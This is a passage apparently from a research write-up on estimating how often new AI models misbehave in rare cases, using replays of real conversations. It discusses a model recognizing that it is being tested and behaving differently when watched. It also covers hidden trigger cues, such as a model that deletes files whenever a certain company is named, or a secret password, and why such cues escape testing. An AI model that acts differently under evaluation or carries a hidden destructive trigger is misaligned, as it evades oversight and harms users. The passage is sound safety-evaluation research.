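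Replays of real conversations should largely avoid this bias. If one model recognized 5% of replays and the other none, the ratio would change by only about 5%, provided that recognition is equally common on dangerous and harmless prompts. But a request that gives an agent an easy chance to do damage may look more like a test than a request for a recipe does. A model could then recognize nearly all the prompts on which it would otherwise misbehave, even if it recognized only 5% of prompts overall.

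An investigator can also compare the models only on prompts where neither appears to recognize a test. This keeps the comparison fair, but it may discard the riskiest prompts.

### Cues missing from the tested prompts

Suppose a new model deletes files whenever a prompt mentions a certain company, but none of the tested prompts mention it. The new and old models behave identically in the test, so the measured risk ratio is 1 and the new model appears blameless.

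A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling riskier conversations and reweighting them. But if the cue comes from a tool new in this release, old conversations won't contain it, so reweighting them can't help.

An investigator has an advantage after an incident because the record of what the model received may include the cue. They can remove parts of the prompt and rerun the model until the deletions stop. If the cue is the company's name, they can search the logs for it. If the name appears in 20 of every million conversations and always triggers a deletion, p1 is at least 20 in a million. This works only if the replay preserves the cue, which may lie outside the text of the prompt, as the date might.

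It's much harder to register a cue that nobody has seen. Direct sampling, replay and forecasts from small query sets depend on the prompts they test. Sampling from an altered model gives the probability for a chosen prompt, and if the prompt lacks the cue, the correct probability may be close to zero. Prompt searches and activation extrapolation can miss the cue too, as in the examples of the secret password and the year 2032.

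Only estimators that work directly from the model's weights could, in principle, account for a cue without a sample that contains it or comes close, because the weights must encode the model's response to the cue even if no tested prompt triggers it. These estimators would still need an estimate of how often the cue appears in real prompts. So far, they work well only on networks with random weights.
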